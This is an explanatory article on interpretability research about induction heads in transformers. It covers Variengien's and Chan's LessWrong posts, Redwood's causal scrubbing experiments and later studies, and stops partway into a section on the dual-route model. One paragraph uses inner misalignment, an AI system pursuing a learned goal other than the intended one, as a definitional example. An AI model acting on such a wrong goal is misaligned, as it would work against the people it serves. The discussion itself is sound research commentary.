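# The LessWrong post "Some common confusion about induction heads" and Lawrence Chan's part in it

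## The post, its author and the two definitions of an induction head

An induction head is a part of a transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. It continues repeated patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current bit of text and copying whatever came next. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a short post published on the forum LessWrong on 28 March 2023, Alexandre Variengien argues that two papers from the AI company Anthropic define the term differently, one by mechanism and the other by behaviour. The published account of the mechanism covers a toy model with two layers, and even there it is incomplete, but people who merge the definitions come to believe that researchers have worked out how these heads operate in large models.

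Variengien wrote the post after six months of interpretability research (work on understanding what happens inside neural networks) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and presents it as personal opinion. Lawrence Chan is not a co-author, but he had drawn the same distinction in an earlier post, *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions (often confuse AI alignment discussions)*. He used induction heads as his first example there and said that a forthcoming post by Variengien would go into more detail. The AI Alignment Forum's *Definitions* page lists the earlier post under Chan's user name, LawrenceC. Chan also co-wrote the research on causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a model, which Variengien cites as evidence that the known mechanism is not the full explanation. Variengien thanks Chan for feedback on drafts, along with Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel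 Nanda and Chris Olah. Nanda and Olah co-wrote both of the Anthropic papers whose definitions the post distinguishes.

### What an attention head computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. For each position in the text it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector initially encodes the token at that position, and each layer of the model adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are assigned higher probabilities.

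Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several, running in parallel. A head computes three vectors for every position, called the query, key and value. It gives the current position and each earlier one a weight based on how well that position's key matches the current position's query. Then it adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the vector at the current position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight.

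Let x_i be the vector at position i. The weight that position i gives to position j is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j), where q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j, and the head's output at position i is the weighted sum of W_O W_V x_j. The four W's are matrices that the model learns in training. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that this computation has two separable parts, with queries and keys determining where a head reads from and values determining what it passes on. Both definitions of an induction head include one requirement for each part.

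### The circuit in the two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They left out the MLP layers, the blocks of artificial neurons that hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs.

Suppose a text contains "Mrs. Dursley" and, later, "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the right continuation is "ley". A single head cannot predict this by induction. At the second "urs", it would have to attend to the earlier "ley" because "urs" came before it, but a head in the first layer can only compare the current token with the candidate token, and the embedding of "ley" contains no information about the token before it. This is why models with one layer have no induction heads.

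A model with two layers avoids this problem. A previous-token head in the first layer attends mainly to the token just before each position. At the first "ley", it records in that position's vector that the previous token was "urs". The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from these records and its queries from the tokens themselves. At the second "urs", the query matches the key at the first "ley" because both encode "urs", so the head attends to "ley". The other half of the head then copies "ley" into the current vector in a form that raises the logit of "ley". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

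Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of an earlier head feeds into the keys of a later one. To check the account, they computed from the weights whether the match between query and key favours identical tokens, and whether the value path raises the logit of the token it reads. Mostly positive eigenvalues indicate each property, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner of the plot, positive on both measures. They also ran the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. The paper describes this as probably the hardest test one can give them, since random tokens carry none of the usual statistics about which word tends to follow which.

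### The definition by behaviour

Less than three months later, a second Anthropic paper turned that last check into a definition. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wanted to argue that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large models, meaning that the models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. To do that, they needed a way to identify induction heads in models with many layers and with MLPs, where it is much harder to work out a mechanism from the weights. They also conceded that the first paper had been vague. It had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and called the heads in that cluster induction heads.

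So they defined an induction head as any head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. One is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. The other is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The definition does not specify a previous-token head or any other source for the keys.

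Olsson and colleagues score each property. For prefix matching, they generate 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The score is the average attention that the head gives, from each token, to whatever followed that same token in earlier repeats. For copying, they take 25 random tokens and trace the head's output directly to the logits, ignoring what later layers do with it. They subtract the mean, discard the negative values and compute how much of the remaining boost goes to the attended token. They then rescale this score to run from −1 to 1. They average both scores over ten examples.

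In the pattern A B … A, a head with a high prefix matching score attends from the second A to B. Olsson and colleagues corrected their own wording on this point in September 2022. Variengien and Chan both wrote in their posts that the head attends to the first A, but a head that did so would copy A instead of B.

Random tokens are useful because, in ordinary prose, a head can look as if it is doing induction when it isn't. A simple copying head might attend to an earlier "ley" because "ley" is generally a plausible token to follow "urs", whether or not the two have appeared together in this text. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, little besides the repetition helps predict the next token, so a head that attends to the right token must be using the repetition.

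A test like this is easy to run on any model whose activations one can inspect. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioural criterion to publicly available models and reported his results in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. One was head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL. When he gave the model two copies of a paragraph from Harry Potter, virtually every token in the second copy attended, in that head, to the token that had followed it in the first. This is strong evidence about what the head does with repeated text, but no evidence about which earlier heads supply its keys.

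Olsson and colleagues show that in small attention-only models the scores agree well with measures taken from the weights, so the two definitions pick out much the same heads. Variengien adds that every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one, but a head can score highly without the two-head circuit. Nanda's glossary of the field uses "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for any head that behaves the right way. A clear group of heads scores well above chance, but there is no sharp cutoff between them and the rest.

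### The two-head circuit is the minimal case

The first of the post's three points is that a previous-token head feeding an induction head is the simplest way to get the behaviour, but not the only one. Elhage and colleagues had already written this. They call the circuit the "minimal way to create an induction head" and mention two-layer models that develop a head attending a little further back than the previous token. An induction head can use information from such a head to match a longer prefix. Given X A B … X A, it would look for an earlier A that also had X in front of it. On "Mrs. Durs" this means matching both "D" and "urs", which makes an accidental match less likely.

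Early evidence that induction heads match longer prefixes came from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. In another comment published with the second paper, he described replacing the attention scores of induction heads in two-layer models with a simple rule, under which the head attends to exact one-token matches and otherwise to the first token. As Olsson and colleagues print the comment, this rule restored about 65% of the performance lost when the head is disabled. Adding two-token matches restored another 10%.

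Even the model that Elhage and colleagues used as the clean example in the first paper turned out to use more than the minimal two-head circuit. One of the paper's diagrams showed the induction heads drawing on a single head in the first layer. Olah later traced this to a bug in a software library, which had in effect filtered out other kinds of composition. According to the correction now in the paper, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head remains as important as before.

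An induction head can also use positions instead of marks. Some models add a code for each token's position to its vector. An earlier head at the second "urs" can then attend to the first "urs" and copy its position. The induction head adds one to that position, uses the result as its query, and so attends to "ley". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds the later head's query. Elhage and colleagues call such methods pointer arithmetic. Their toy models could not use them, because those models add position information only when computing queries and keys, so no head can copy it to another token.

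### Where Chan draws the line

The two posts differ on which of these variants count as "mechanistic" induction heads. Chan's mechanistic definition covers heads that implement copying by Q-composition or K-composition, which includes the two-head circuit, the longer prefixes and the pointer arithmetic. Variengien reserves "mechanistic induction head" for the two-head circuit because that is what people usually have in mind when they talk about *the* induction mechanism, but grants that Elhage and colleagues used the term more broadly.

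If someone shows that a head in a real model matches three preceding tokens, Chan's definition still counts it as a mechanistic induction head and treats the finding as only a refinement, while the narrow definition no longer counts it as one. The wider definition fits what Elhage and colleagues wrote, but it is less informative about any given head, since "some earlier head feeds its queries or keys" leaves open what the head matches on.

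Chan's post, which he wrote in about two hours for a writing workshop, discusses that trade-off throughout and treats induction heads as one case of a general problem. He argues that behavioural definitions are easier to check, because one can put the thing in the relevant situation and watch what it does. They also work before anyone understands the underlying mechanism. People could identify fire as the hot, orange stuff that cooks food long before they understood combustion, while those who defined it as the escape of phlogiston made a false theory part of the definition. He adds that sometimes the behaviour is what one cares about.

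A correct mechanistic definition is useful because it lets us predict more. If we know that a head runs on a particular circuit, Chan says, we can predict how it will respond to somewhat different text and what will happen when we disable other parts of the model. A head identified by its behaviour may also be running several other heuristics, which makes the same predictions much less reliable. He also thinks that mechanistic categories are more likely to be real, because a shared behaviour can group together things that have little else in common. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, a later paper, splits induction heads into those that copy tokens and those that copy the meanings of whole words.

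Chan's other example from machine learning is inner misalignment, which is roughly when an AI system has learned the wrong goal. It can be defined by behaviour, as the system competently doing things its original reward function would have scored badly, or by mechanism, as the final goals represented inside the system not matching human preferences. Nobody can check the mechanistic definition without far better interpretability tools.

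Chan and Variengien attribute the confusion to readers, not to the Anthropic papers. Chan points out that the second paper openly defines the heads by behaviour. Variengien says it would be overly optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model from its activity on random tokens, but adds in a footnote that the papers make no such claim. Their evidence that readers are confused comes mostly from conversation. Both mention talking to people who mix up the definitions, and Variengien links to two introductory texts that switch between them, but neither tries to count how common the mistake is. It is easy to make, though, because Olsson and colleagues set out to show that their behavioural heads "coincide with the mechanistic picture for small models", and a reader who forgets "for small models" is left with the belief that Variengien warns against.

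## How causal scrubbing tested the two-head explanation

Variengien's claim that the two-head circuit is incomplete even in a two-layer model rests mainly on one set of experiments, which use a method that Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in December 2022. People cite the work as "Chan et al." because its eight authors appear in alphabetical order.

Any explanation of a model also implies what doesn't matter, and causal scrubbing tests that implication. The two-head explanation implies that an induction head's keys depend only on the previous-token head, but other first-layer heads also feed into those keys. If the explanation is right, replacing those other heads' contributions with what they would have contributed on unrelated text should leave the model's predictions just as good. If the predictions get worse, the explanation has left out something the model uses.

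### The procedure

A researcher first writes the model's computation as a graph and marks the paths that matter according to the explanation. The researcher then runs the model on one text while feeding all the unmarked paths from a second text, picked at random. Finally, the researcher measures the loss, a number that is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next.

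The same component often lies on several paths, and only some of those paths may matter. A first-layer head might be important for an induction head's keys but not for its values. Each path therefore gets its own copy of the input, so the head can run on the real text for the keys and on the other text for the values. The computation required grows quickly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which presents a search method inspired by causal scrubbing, describes scrubbing as impractical for somewhat complicated explanations because the number of paths grows exponentially.

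The full algorithm can also test claims about what a component computes. Suppose a component is claimed to register only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If that is right, its activations on inputs starting with 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. The algorithm works back from the output and makes all such swaps at once, along with the swaps on the unimportant paths. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this means intervening on every connection in the network. The induction experiments mostly needed only the simpler swaps on unimportant paths, because they tested claims about which paths matter.

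Researchers had usually tested a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. The Redwood team objects that this tests the wrong claim. Calling a head unimportant for induction means that it carries no information relevant to induction, not that the model would run equally well without it. Later layers have learned to work with the head's normal outputs, which may not include zero or the average. Feeding the head another text keeps its outputs normal and removes only their connection to the text at hand.

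The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* uses an imaginary model to illustrate the problem. The model normally relies on two modules but has learned to use a third whenever the second outputs zero. If a researcher sets the second module's output to zero, the third takes over and the model still performs well, so the second module looks useless. If the researcher instead replaces that output with one from another text, the model performs worse, which correctly shows that the second module matters.

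The choice makes a large difference. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that picks the right one of two names to finish a sentence. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone favours the right name as strongly as the whole model does. The circuit scored 0.956 when they replaced everything else with averages, and 0.644 when they used activations from other prompts.

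### The simple explanation recovers 35%

The Redwood team ran the induction experiment on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using 300-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They number heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 1.5 is in the second layer. They identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from the attention patterns on text such as "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". Head 0.0 was the previous-token head.

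They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. To find these, they compared two simple rules. One predicts the next token from the current token alone, using how often the two occur together. The other also raises the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier in the same passage. A token qualified if the second rule did better on average by at least a small margin. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in any particular passage, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the model uses it.

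On these tokens the model's loss was 0.160. When the team fed the two induction heads a different passage and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the heads contribute, and so it is what an explanation of them has to account for. The team scored each explanation by how much of this gap it closes:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − scrubbed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

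The ablated loss is 0.213, and the scrubbed loss is the model's loss when only the paths in the explanation carry the real passage. An explanation in which the induction heads contribute nothing scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

The two-head explanation includes a claim about each of the induction head's three inputs. Its values and queries are said to come straight from the token embeddings, without passing through the first layer. Its keys are said to come only from the previous-token head, which the team required to read from the previous token in every passage. Tested separately, the claims recover 90% of the loss for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries. Tested together, they recover 35%. That leaves the loss at about 0.194 (0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053), closer to its level with no working induction heads than to its normal level.

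The Redwood team described the experiment to some of the Anthropic researchers who wrote the induction heads paper and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right.

### What the refinements added

The team then looked for what the simple explanation had left out, and tested five revised versions.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
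| Two-head circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Average attention in the first layer added | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Last three tokens added | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Previous-token and self-attending heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| More specific account of the self-attending heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head added | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 |

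The team first revised the explanation after noticing that many first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token. These heads change the token's vector in a predictable way, which an induction head can learn to account for. So the team let the induction heads read from all the first-layer heads, but took the first-layer attention patterns from the other passage. The induction heads could then use the first-layer heads' average behavior, but not how their attention depends on the current text. This nearly doubled the score, to 62%.

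The second revision let the queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it. This allows for heads that match longer prefixes, which Elhage and colleagues had described. The score rose to 76%. Saanum (2025) reports that some induction heads in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B (about 1.5 billion parameters), also take account of the tokens before the match when several earlier matches compete.

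The test itself caused part of the remaining shortfall. Three first-layer heads tend to attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for example, one of them attends to all the previous occurrences of "Democratic". Because these heads read plain token embeddings, the result is the same as if they had attended only to the current token. But when the test swaps in an attention pattern from another passage, the heads attend to the wrong positions and their output is garbled. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%.

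The Redwood team was happy with recovering 91% but not with the explanation, because saying that these four heads matter somehow is a weaker claim than saying what they do. An explanation on which every path matters would recover 100% and be uninformative. So the team went back to the second revision and added the claim that, for the purposes of the queries, the three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token. This recovers 86%, but it is a better result because the explanation rules out much more.

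The last revision deals with the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe. It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The team sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped attention patterns only within each group. That brought the score to 89%, although they describe this classification as clearly somewhat wrong.

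The simple explanation was nearly right about copying, since values never recover less than 90%. It mostly lacked detail about how the heads determine where to attend. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, finds the same split in a "fuzzy" induction head that responds to poetry. The fuzziness is entirely in the queries and keys, and once the head attends to a token, it copies that token like any other induction head.

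In every row of the table, the combined score is also within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the two-head circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 36%. Because the scores roughly multiply, three claims that each look tolerable can together make a poor explanation.

### How to read the 35%

The score is negative if the scrubbed model does worse than the baseline, and it can exceed 100%, so it isn't a fraction of the mechanism.

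The percentage recovered also depends heavily on the baseline. When the Redwood team applied the same method to a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, they used a much worse baseline, the loss with shuffled labels. Their full explanation recovered 72%. Yet the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would get 0.573. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, a later Redwood paper, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) explain that if a model is usually right and very confident, the baseline loss is so high that even a poor explanation can score near 100%. The 72% therefore doesn't show that the team understood the parenthesis model twice as well as the induction heads.

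Shlegeris wrote in a comment that, after a few months, his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret these numbers. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With scores this low, he thought, one has to treat the explanations as partially correct and ask how useful that makes them. He found it plausible that they were already good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless". He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

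Variengien links to a comment by Shlegeris on this question and is just as unsure whether the two-head account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on". But he thinks it is probably the best short description available, meaning that no other choice of a single path for each of the three inputs would recover more. This is compatible with a score of 35% and explains why the circuit remains the standard textbook account.

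A low score is still informative, because a correct and complete explanation would not produce one, but a high score is harder to interpret. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post published the day before Variengien's, shows that a false explanation can score 100%. It uses small artificial programs whose workings are known in advance. One program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number. To test this, causal scrubbing swaps the last number for one from another list. Half the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes a −1, which cancels the mistake and makes the error 0. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes a 1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation scores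 100%.

This kind of cancellation is most likely when the model performs badly to begin with, because a swap then has more room to improve its answers by accident. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual examples instead of the average. In the discussion below it, one of the method's authors regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of explanations. It would have been better, the commenter wrote, to say that it derives a strong prediction from an explanation, which one can then check, though false explanations sometimes make true predictions.

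Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reran the induction experiment on a two-layer model of the same design, again with 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. To avoid cancellation, they counted any change in the loss on a token as an error, whether the prediction got better or worse. The simple explanation scored 28.2%, and a version close to the first revision scored 48.6%, compared with 35% and 62% before. The comparison is rough because they included every token, not only those where induction tends to help, and the Redwood team had already found that this lowers the scores. Still, the simple explanation does no better under the stricter measure. Cancellation is more of a concern for the scores of 86% and above.

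Some errors don't show up even on individual examples. If an explanation treats a whole sorting procedure as one step, causal scrubbing cannot show which sorting algorithm the model uses. It also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Redwood Research also warns that leaving something out can make an explanation look better than it is. Some models have components that suppress a rule when it doesn't apply. On text where the rule does apply, those components only make predictions worse, so an explanation that omits them overstates how much the rule helps.

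### What became of the method

In January 2024 Shlegeris reviewed the work on LessWrong. He called it a solid intellectual contribution and still thought its measure of how much an explanation covers was by far the most reasonable one. He saw its main contribution as negative results. The experiments had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people claimed, and he linked to Variengien's post for a clearer statement of this. These results led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, and he was glad they did. He wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations, because he believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful one for a model beyond toy scale.

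He says the method had little influence on other researchers because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes people's explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. A commenter replied that there had been more follow-up than he suggested, mostly on tiny models. The commenter had used a home-made version of causal scrubbing to check published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and found that the explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. But the commenter agreed that uptake was slow partly because the method keeps showing that explanations are not very faithful.

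Research from 2026, using other methods and larger models, supports Shlegeris's doubts about single scores. When averages replaced the rest of the model, the name-picking circuit that scored 0.956 gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on more than 97% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a circuit can reproduce a model's successes without explaining how the model reaches its answers. Their test addresses a weakness similar to the one behind cancellation, because a good average hides large disagreements on particular inputs.

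Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit found for one task is specific to that task. They used two automatic methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks, in models with up to about four billion parameters. Disabling a task's circuit usually did much more damage than disabling a random set of components of the same size and type, which would normally count as evidence for the circuit. But with one of the methods, disabling the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The two methods' circuits for the same task also had less in common than the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

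*Causal Scrubbing* had anticipated AI systems that would write explanations for researchers to check. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried this with four language models on 84 small circuits whose workings were already known. The models produced useful explanations of individual components and of whole circuits, but the main obstacle was still the lack of a reliable way to check them.

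## What a high induction score leaves out

The causal scrubbing experiments on induction heads measured the loss only where induction tends to help. Variengien's third point in *Some common confusion about induction heads* is about what else these heads might do. He argues that a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens is weak evidence of its general behaviour. He suspects that some heads do complicated processing that depends on the rich structure of ordinary text. Random tokens lack this structure, so these heads would do induction there because nothing else helps.

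He compares this to studying a neuron on one narrow kind of text. The neuron may also respond to things that never occur in that text, so the study wouldn't show what it does in general.

### Heads that translate

His first example comes from the paper that introduced the behavioural definition. Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads with more abstract abilities in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and found one that works across languages. When the same passage appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier word that corresponds to the one coming next, so its attention jumps around where the word order differs.

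Another head matches patterns. The researchers wrote lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and the template's number. At the colon after "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line with "April fish", which has the same pattern (a month and an animal), rather than to the line with "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention goes to the correct positions.

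Both heads count as induction heads under the behavioural definition, as does a third that simply copies repeated text.

| Head | Prefix matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal copier has the lowest prefix matching score of the three, so this score doesn't indicate which heads do something more abstract. The translation head does have a low copying score, and on translated text it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers need to process its output further.

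Olsson and colleagues also suggested a version of the fallback idea. They thought these heads might run a general algorithm that "reverts to the special case of copying" when the text repeats, since translating English into English is just copying. On this account, translating and copying are the same operation on different inputs, and "induction head" is a fair name for a head that does both. If Variengien is right, though, induction may be only a secondary function of the head. Three hand-picked heads are too few to show which case is more common, and Olsson and colleagues call the examples anecdotal.

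### Four high-scoring heads in GPT-2 small

Variengien's other example is the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, which he helped to discover. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task, which they call indirect object identification, is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it.

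Of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, four from this circuit are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so they qualify as behavioural induction heads. Two of them, 9.6 and 9.9, are name movers. At the final "to", literal induction would mean attending to "the", the word after the earlier "to". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead, and on average 59% of their attention goes to the correct name.

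The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, do attend as induction heads should. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John". But "went" would be a bad prediction there, and the circuit instead uses their output to signal to later heads that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared. The copying score cannot capture this role, because it measures only a head's direct effect on the logits.

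The name movers are therefore better evidence for Variengien's point, since they don't perform induction on this task. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 still do, and only how later heads use the result is unusual. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, so their results don't show how often any of the four heads behaves this way in ordinary text.

### Heads that need context but score low

In the comments, Aryaman Arora asked whether the opposite error could occur, where heads do something like induction on ordinary text but stay inactive on random tokens because they are so unlike the training data.

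Variengien wasn't sure, but he described a then-unpublished result from REMIX, a Redwood research programme. The researchers took one head at a time, replaced the distant part of its input with text from another passage, and measured how much worse the model became at using context to predict. Some heads in GPT-2 small mattered by this measure but had low induction scores. Nobody knew what those heads were doing, or whether it resembled induction.

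### Olah's case that induction is the main thing

Chris Olah made the fullest case for the other side in 2023, in the comments on a LessWrong post by Shlegeris. Shlegeris had suggested that Elhage and colleagues, too, had only described what some heads do on a particular kind of text, since those heads also do an unspecified amount of other things. He cited Chan's post on behavioural and mechanistic definitions to support this.

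Olah "moderately" disagreed. He thought that "most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads", although they might do a little else. His evidence was an informal look at what these heads do on many random examples of text, which gave him a strong sense that they mainly do induction.

He also distinguished between describing a component imprecisely and overlooking that it does several things. If someone thinks a neuron detects golden retrievers, and it later turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds of dog, the original theory was wrong, but the neuron was still doing one thing. He argued that Redwood's refinements likewise improved the description of induction heads without showing that the heads do lots of unrelated things.

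The refinements didn't surprise him either. The first Anthropic paper had already described heads that match longer prefixes. It had also presented induction heads as a type of copying head, so some general copying was to be expected. He admitted that the software bug had misled the team about the heads in their two-layer model, but they had chosen that model as the simplest case they could find and never meant it to be representative.

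Olah acknowledged that it was "perfectly possible that induction heads are in the slightly polysemantic regime" (polysemantic means doing several unrelated things). He thought a head that mostly does one thing is good enough for much of interpretability, because its other behaviours will interfere only mildly with the analysis. He would worry much more about a neuron that seems to detect numbers divisible by seven but turns out to do mostly other things on a broader range of text.

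Shlegeris was sympathetic and conceded, correctly, that the causal scrubbing results probably weren't about this question. Those experiments tested how the heads find the right token in places where induction tends to help. A head could do nothing but induction and still do badly on that test because its induction is complicated, or it could pass perfectly while doing something unrelated in the rest of the text.

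Olah does share the general concern behind Variengien's third point. In the same discussion, he said one of his biggest worries about interpretability was explanations that hold only on narrow kinds of text. In Anthropic's early days, he had studied how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions, and a simple explanation began to emerge. It failed when he went back to the full range of training text, where the components he thought he understood were often mainly doing other things. Repeated random tokens are at least as narrow as arithmetic expressions, so his confidence in induction heads has to rest on his informal look at ordinary text, and the scores add little to it.

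### Do induction heads exist?

The dispute resurfaced in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue published on 1 December 2023. One participant claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the name means heads whose behaviour induction explains well. One participant's favourite measure was the proportion of what is going on that has been explained, and by that measure "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation.

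That figure seemed "crazy low" to another participant, who asked how much of the performance lost by disabling the heads would come back if a few lines of strict-induction code replaced them. The answer was far more than 1%, perhaps 10–20%, which also seemed about right given the causal scrubbing results. Both figures were guesses, and they differ mostly because they use different measures. Strict induction may recover a fair share of what the heads contribute to prediction while leaving out most of the detail of what they compute.

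In the dialogue, the defender of induction heads argued that some heads look very much like induction heads, others seem to have nothing to do with induction, and the same motif recurs across models. The defender saw this as more structure than one would find if models were incomprehensible, but did not insist that any head does only induction or that the mechanism is clean, and thought there were many variants.

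The dialogue also describes an attempt to explain what one head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, does on all kinds of text. The head lowers the probability of tokens that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text, including the right answer in the name-picking circuit. Researchers restricted the head to roughly this behaviour and measured the loss across all of this text. This recovered 77% of the head's contribution, or 30–40% when they used a more specific account of how the head works. The sceptical side replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation.

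### High-scoring heads on ordinary text

Later research mostly supports Olah on the heads that score highly. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports four induction heads, found with synthetic text, in the language model OLMoE. The paper then tests them on web text, at positions where induction points to the right token. Disabling the four heads reduced the accuracy of the model's top guess 7.5 times as much as disabling random heads from the same layers, and the effect on the right token's logit was 13.5 times as large. So these heads perform induction outside the synthetic test, though the experiment doesn't cover positions where induction doesn't help.

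*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) has some evidence about the rest of the text. It measures how far a head's effect at a particular occurrence of a token departs from a predicted average. On natural text, the induction heads in GPT-2 small rank in the bottom third of the network's heads on this measure. On repeated text, four of them, including head 6.9 from the name-picking circuit, show the largest increases of any head.

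This counts against the fallback idea, at least for these heads. If they did rich processing on ordinary text and used induction only when nothing else helped, we would expect them to depart from the average there too. Instead they do comparatively little until something repeats. But an average can still hide what they do on rare sentences like the one about Mary and John.

Olah's expectation of longer matches has also held up in a larger model. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) analyses attention in Mistral-7B on 100 stretches of text of 2,048 tokens each. After allowing for distance, the heads attend over twice as strongly to a token when the two tokens before it match the latest two as when only one does. Matching three tokens raises the attention further. Longer matches are useful in ordinary text because, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure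 in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, words like "the" and "New" can have many different successors even within one text, so matching a single token often isn't enough.

Heads also differ in how they divide their attention among several matches. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at where the heads attended. Head 1 in layer 15 favoured the most recent repetition, head 6 favoured the first, and head 4 spread its attention about equally over all of them. Head 7 did the same but also attended to the surrounding tokens.

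They then scrambled the third repetition, so that it no longer helped predict what came next. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In a harder test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in a mixed order. Earlier occurrences of each word now had several successors, and only those from the same version were useful. Most of the heads attended more to the right version. Head 7 attended to all versions equally for the first three phrases and then came close to the ideal pattern.

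The prefix matching score cannot show any of this. It counts attention to the right token in any earlier repeat, so a head that always picks the first repeat and one that always picks the last can get the same score. But all of these strategies are ways of doing induction, so they fit Olah's comparison with the dog detector better than the idea of unrelated behaviours. Saanum and Schulz used only repeated or scrambled phrases, so they did not test what the heads do when nothing repeats.

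### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues at Northeastern University asked whether the heads that copy random tokens are also the ones that copy meaningful words. They studied four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each, including Llama-2-7b.

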